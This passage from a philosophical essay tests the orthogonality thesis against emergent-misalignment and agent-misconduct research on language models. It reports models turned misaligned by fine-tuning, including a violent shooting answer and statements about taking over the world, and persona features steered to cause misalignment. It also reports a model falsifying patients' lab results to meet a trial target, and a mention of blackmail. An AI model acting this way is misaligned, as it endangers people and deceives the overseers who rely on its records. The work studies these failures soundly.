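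But it is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal. In *Machines learning values* (2020), Petersen says that judging one final value against another seems to require some further standard. In the earlier paper, he calls the problem Hume's dilemma. If the machine has a reason to change its goal, that reason comes from a deeper goal it had all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary, and the machine hasn't learned anything.

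Petersen replies that coherence can be the standard for judging goals without being a goal itself. When Dickens's Scrooge comes to value good cheer above money, we think he has found a better goal. Even if we could say that he wanted happiness all along and has found a better means to it, that goal gives him very little guidance until he decides what happiness consists in. To decide, he has to make his vague aims, his beliefs and his possible plans fit together, and in doing so he settles what his final goal is.

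Petersen knows that coherence alone won't make anyone good, and he cites Gibbard's Caligula, who coherently aims at suffering. He therefore adds some facts about software:

1. A machine relies on its later selves to carry out its plans, so its goals have to fit with theirs.
2. Programs can copy and divide themselves. There is no sharp line between a later version of a machine and a separate machine that inherits its goal.
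3. The machine stands in the same relation to whoever came before it, including its human designers. It will see that they wanted paperclips in order to hold paper together, and will interpret its goal accordingly.
4. The designers' goals are connected in the same way with other people's. So the machine will end up looking for coherence among everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is simply what ethical reasoning is.

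The third step seems wrong. A machine can need its successors to do what it wants without needing to do what its makers wanted. Similarly, a woman may know that her parents had a child so that someone would take over the farm, and still become a dancer. The fourth step relies on the absence of sharp lines, but two things can differ greatly without a sharp line between them, as noon and midnight do. A copy that shares the machine's goal clearly differs from a person trying to stop the machine.

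Petersen also treats learning a final goal as nearly the same as reasoning about it. But people acquire complicated tastes in music by listening, without weighing reasons, and a machine might acquire a complicated goal in a similar way. If so, its goal could be complicated and terrible without any gap in its reasoning.

Petersen concedes that someone might specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and that a superintelligence with a goal that simple would have nothing to learn about its goal. Then, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because each of his claims is plausible but they are less likely to all be true. Six independent claims that were each 82% likely, for example, would have about a 30% chance of all being true. Even 30% seems too high, given the problems with the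 third and fourth steps.

### Whether intelligence needs values to work at all

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no realistic intelligence could separate its knowledge from its values. In living things the two evolved together because both helped organisms survive. A bitter taste is both a bad experience and a prediction that the food may be poisonous. An animal's vision picks out dangers and opportunities and filters out most of the background.

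Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks machines need something similar because of the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding what is relevant without first examining everything. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which allows 30^60 or roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences. No computer could check them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than a chessboard. He argues that a paperclip maximiser trying to remove every obstacle to its plans would have to consider not only humans but also termites, rust, earthquakes and nesting birds. If it replaced wood with metal because of the termites, it would have more rust to deal with. He concludes that it would never finish dealing with all the obstacles.

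According to Heylighen, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, avoid this problem by absorbing human values along with human knowledge. They learn from enormous amounts of text which words plausibly follow which. Most published writing condemns murder and theft, so a model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce something like "morally wrong". He says there is zero probability that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would suggest human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

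An agent that examined every possibility would never act, but an agent can have a sense of what is relevant without having many values, let alone good ones. Chess programs, for example, beat the best human players without checking all 4 × 10^88 sequences, because they have methods for selecting which moves to examine, and their only goal is to win. Heylighen's answer is that such shortcuts work only for particular kinds of problem, which may be true. Yet a single-minded person, such as an embezzler, also focuses on relevant obstacles, such as auditors, without listing every conceivable one. The frame problem doesn't explain why a machine couldn't learn to do the same when its goal is to make paperclips.

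The argument about language models has a different weakness, which is that the models learn how villains behave as well as how decent people do. Human writing includes Sade's novels and the speeches of Ennius's Medea, and whether a continuation is plausible depends on what comes before it. Heylighen says that developers need to train models to refuse when criminals ask for help, and that a model trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. If a model might consider blackmail as a step towards a harmless goal, it is hard to be sure that the probability of other wicked steps is zero. Even if language models were as decent as Heylighen believes, Bostrom's claim is about what kinds of agent are possible. Heylighen allows that a misguided company might try to build an agent that cared only about maximising a single quantity, though he thinks it would be too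 inefficient to threaten us.

If Heylighen were right about the frame problem, an agent that cared only about paperclips could not be very intelligent. That would refute Bostrom's thesis, which covers nearly every goal, but not the compatibility claim, because a rich set of values need not be a moral one. Evolution gave animals values that helped them survive and reproduce, sometimes at the expense of others. A cat, for example, has a rich set of values that direct its attention to mice. Atreus wanted many things besides revenge, including a throne, and he had no trouble seeing what was relevant to his plan to feed Thyestes his own sons.

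## What trained AI systems add to the evidence

Heylighen says that language models absorb decent values along with everything else they learn from human writing. Researchers can test part of this claim by training copies of one model on different material and comparing how the copies behave. After a model has learned to predict the next word in a text, developers fine-tune it, or train it further on smaller sets of examples, partly so that it will answer helpfully and refuse to assist with crimes.

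Some tests measure what a model can say about right and wrong, and others measure what it does. A high score on the first kind is weak evidence of how the model will act, because a model, like a person, can say that an act is wrong and still do it.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When they then asked it about unrelated matters, some of its answers included statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. They called this "emergent misalignment", because broadly bad conduct had emerged from training on one narrow task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. The result with educational material suggests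 that flawed code alone doesn't produce the change, and that the change depends on what providing the code implies about the assistant's character.

The effect is real but smaller than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate was 20% on eight questions chosen after the fact, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, 7.5% of answers from the copy trained on insecure code were misaligned, against 0.2% from a copy trained on secure code. They also tested 12 open-weight models. Only two became misaligned in both training runs, and three more in one run. They asked one of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure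 code described threatening the person with a gun, making them beg, and shooting them.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models and used GPT-4o to grade their answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behavior. The misaligned copies showed no noticeable loss of knowledge.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
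|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

None of the four models lost a statistically detectable amount of accuracy on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Two scored about 2.3 points lower, but the test had only 228 questions, so that could be chance. The test also measured knowledge rather than planning, so it can't show that the models kept every ability.

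Training on insecure code did damage one ability, playing a character consistently. Costa and Vicente asked models to fill in questionnaires while playing a hundred different characters. After the training, the answers became more extreme, and a model playing the same character was less likely to give the same answer twice. The measure of consistency fell by 75% on average, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of that damage had nothing to do with bad conduct. This limits how far the result supports a follower of Railton, who thinks moral and factual learning share a root and might say that losing decency damages a model's grasp of people.

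### What the experiments say about compatibility

These experiments support the compatibility claim with a controlled comparison, which history can't provide. We can't rerun Otto Ohlendorf's life with a different education to see whether he would still have commanded a killing unit. But the researchers could train two copies of the same model differently, and afterward the copies knew about equally much but behaved very differently.

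The support is limited, because it is unclear whether a language model has final ends at all. A model that writes about ruling the world in a few answers out of a hundred and is polite in the rest doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. The experiments show that ability can go with bad conduct, but someone who thinks bad conduct requires bad ends has to argue for that separately. The experiments also have no bearing on neutrality, because the researchers changed the models by training them, not by giving them an argument. A Kantian can therefore say that the models never had a chance to reject the change by reasoning about it.

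### Why the bad traits arrive together

The traits that appeared in these models had little to do with the training examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice in the same fields did not. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

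To find out why, Wang and colleagues separated the model's internal activity into patterns and looked for those that had become stronger. They called the most important one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned copies made them behave better. The likely explanation is that a model learns from human writing to imitate many sorts of character, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more like the sort of character who would give it, who also has other vices. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that training produces general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject.

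If this is right, the values of present language models are hard to change separately. It is easier to make a model that is bad in many ways than one that gives dangerous advice about brakes but is otherwise kind. This training method produces some combinations of intelligence and goals much more readily than others. Bostrom's thesis allows for that, since he claims only that the combinations are possible. But the finding is evidence against the assumption that a designer could choose a machine's values one at a time.

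The fact that a model's moral traits change together doesn't link goodness to intelligence, however, because training can shift them toward either good or bad. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and removed the misalignment by training it on about 200 harmless examples.

There is also evidence that careful training can teach a model a narrow skill without causing wider misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models at intervals during training. On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before any wider misalignment appeared, so stopping early usually kept most of the skill and avoided the misalignment. Stopping early worked less well with reckless medical advice, which is closer in content to the questions about harm.

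Villainous characters don't account for all of the damage. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some. Apparently, any kind of further training can weaken what a model learned in its safety training.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and how misaligned it became. If size were a good measure of ability, this would suggest that more capable models are easier to corrupt. But the correlation rests on 13 models and may come mostly from the two with the largest effects. Larger models may also learn more from the same examples, whether those examples are good or bad.

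### Whether abler models know more about morality

Models that reason at length before answering tend to do better on tests of moral reasoning. In a study of models playing teachers (*EMNLP*, 2025), seven reasoning models scored higher than seven others on a scale of moral development. Such scales place a person who obeys rules to avoid punishment near the bottom and one who reasons from principles near the top. But the same researchers also tested one model, Qwen3-235B, with its reasoning mode on and off, and they report that reasoning made it more likely to produce harmful responses when someone slipped malicious instructions into the prompt.

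A model may also score high on moral reasoning partly because of its style. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) checked whether features such as the length and complexity of an answer predicted its moral stage in 13 models, and none did so reliably. This is mildly reassuring about the tests, but it doesn't show whether general ability predicts moral stage, because length and complexity don't measure ability.

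A model can also know the right answer but abandon it under pressure. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested nine models by applying misleading pressure on questions they had first answered correctly. On factual questions, the more accurate models gave in less often, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and giving in. On moral questions, the correlation was +0.03, practically zero. On average, the models gave in on 37.1% of the moral questions and 31.8% of the factual ones. With only nine models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship in either direction, so it doesn't establish that ability makes no difference to how firmly models hold to their moral answers.

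### Whether abler models behave better

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without extended reasoning in economic games. In their public goods game, each of four players can keep some points or put them into a pool, which the experimenters double and divide equally. A player gets back only half of what he puts in, so in a single round he always ends up with more points by keeping them, although the group does best if everyone contributes. In the dictator game, a player decides how much to give to someone who can do nothing in return. The table lists the results without reasoning first, then those with reasoning.

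| Models | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (of 100 trials) | Cooperation in the public goods game (of 100 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 49%, 28% | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

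Reasoning reduced cooperation even within a single model. GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of public goods games when it answered directly and in 33% when it had to reason through 15 steps first.

Keeping one's points in a game isn't a serious wrong, and a model may treat these games as textbook exercises with a known solution. The dictator game is a better test of concern for others because giving never benefits the giver, and there the reasoning models of all four families gave less. But the differences between companies matter as much as this shared tendency. Claude with extended thinking still cooperated almost every time in two of the games, so reasoning alone doesn't produce selfishness. The selfish play wasn't especially clever either. Over ten rounds, groups made up entirely of o1 averaged 740 points, against 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o, though the researchers hadn't told the models that the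 game would repeat. In the human experiments by Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, the more able groups had learned to cooperate.

A more realistic test, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), puts models under pressure in 40 work scenarios where they can reach their target only by breaking a rule. In one, the model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but the database held only 30. Another 25 patients had a laboratory result of 10.5, just over the limit of 10. Minimax-M2.7 decided, without evidence, that these 25 results might be data entry errors and overwrote them all with lower numbers.

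Across 12 models, the share of runs with deliberate misconduct ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok-4.20. GPT-5.5 scored 21.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8%. All four were among their makers' strongest models when Li and colleagues tested them, so highly capable models can evidently behave very differently. Newer models did not reliably behave better than older ones. The misconduct rate rose in four product families and fell in five, which is about what chance would produce.

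The models in these scenarios falsified records to reach a target they had been given, not for its own sake, and they put too little weight on the patients' safety. In that respect they resemble Madoff more than Atreus. Li and colleagues also found that models often judged their own runs unethical when asked about them later. Socrates would have to say that such a model never really knew the act was wrong, and a strict internalist would have to say that it made no sincere moral judgement. Both replies are easier to make about a machine than about a person, because we have less reason to suppose that a machine's verdicts express conviction.

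These studies give little support to the idea that more capable models behave better, but they can't show that capability has no effect. Companies change a model's capability and its safety training at the same time, and the number of models is small.

### Whether human text or training supplies the values

Someone who doubts the orthogonality thesis can accept all this and still argue that the thesis matters little in practice. The most capable AI systems learned from human writing, which is full of moral judgements, and they couldn't have become so capable without it. Perhaps a machine with thoroughly alien goals is possible in principle but can't be produced by training on human writing.

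Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this. They tested a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and would answer nearly any request. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow ways such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general malice.

But models also learn about villains from human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of the patterns behind emergent misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination. They made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of cases by strengthening single patterns.

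The usual reply is therefore that training, not text, determines whether a model plays a decent character or a villain. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett accept evidence that more capable models on the market agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to expensive safety work. They say a capable model without that work does not show the same agreement. This seems right about the correlation, although the version of GPT-4o without safety training suggests that the reply can be overstated. Its developers had still trained it to be helpful, so it isn't a clean test of what text does alone. Text probably makes a decent character easy to bring out, and developers decide whether to do so. Whether the no-tendency claim holds could therefore depend on the market. More capable models might behave better while companies compete on safety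 and worse if they stop.

### Whether people expect a clever machine to be good

Myers and Everett also asked what the public believes. In nine studies, 3,895 participants, mostly British, read about a machine or, in some studies, a man. Those who read that the machine was highly intelligent expected it to be more moral.

This might only mean that they expected it to know more about morality. In later studies, Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help and to avoid hurting people. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. In one study, a breakthrough suddenly made Tom or OmegaAI far more intelligent. On a seven-point scale, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for Tom and 2.5 for OmegaAI. Ratings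 of moral motivation also rose, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI, so participants expected a more intelligent agent to care more, especially if it was a machine.

When Myers and Everett asked directly what the breakthrough would change, participants expected the machine to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. The two expectations are consistent, since a well-meaning agent with more power can still do more damage.

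Myers and Everett regard the inference from intelligence to motivation as a "moral illusion". People are certainly mistaken if they think that skill at reaching goals guarantees good goals. But participants had to give some answer about an agent they knew almost nothing about, and in the main studies with a breakthrough, the agent began with very low intelligence. A machine too stupid to recognise that someone needs help can hardly be motivated to help them, so some increase in the ratings is reasonable. Low starting intelligence can't explain the results of two pilot studies, in which the machine was already about as able as current models and participants still rated it as more moral after the breakthrough. But those studies asked only about morality in general, so participants may have been thinking of competence.
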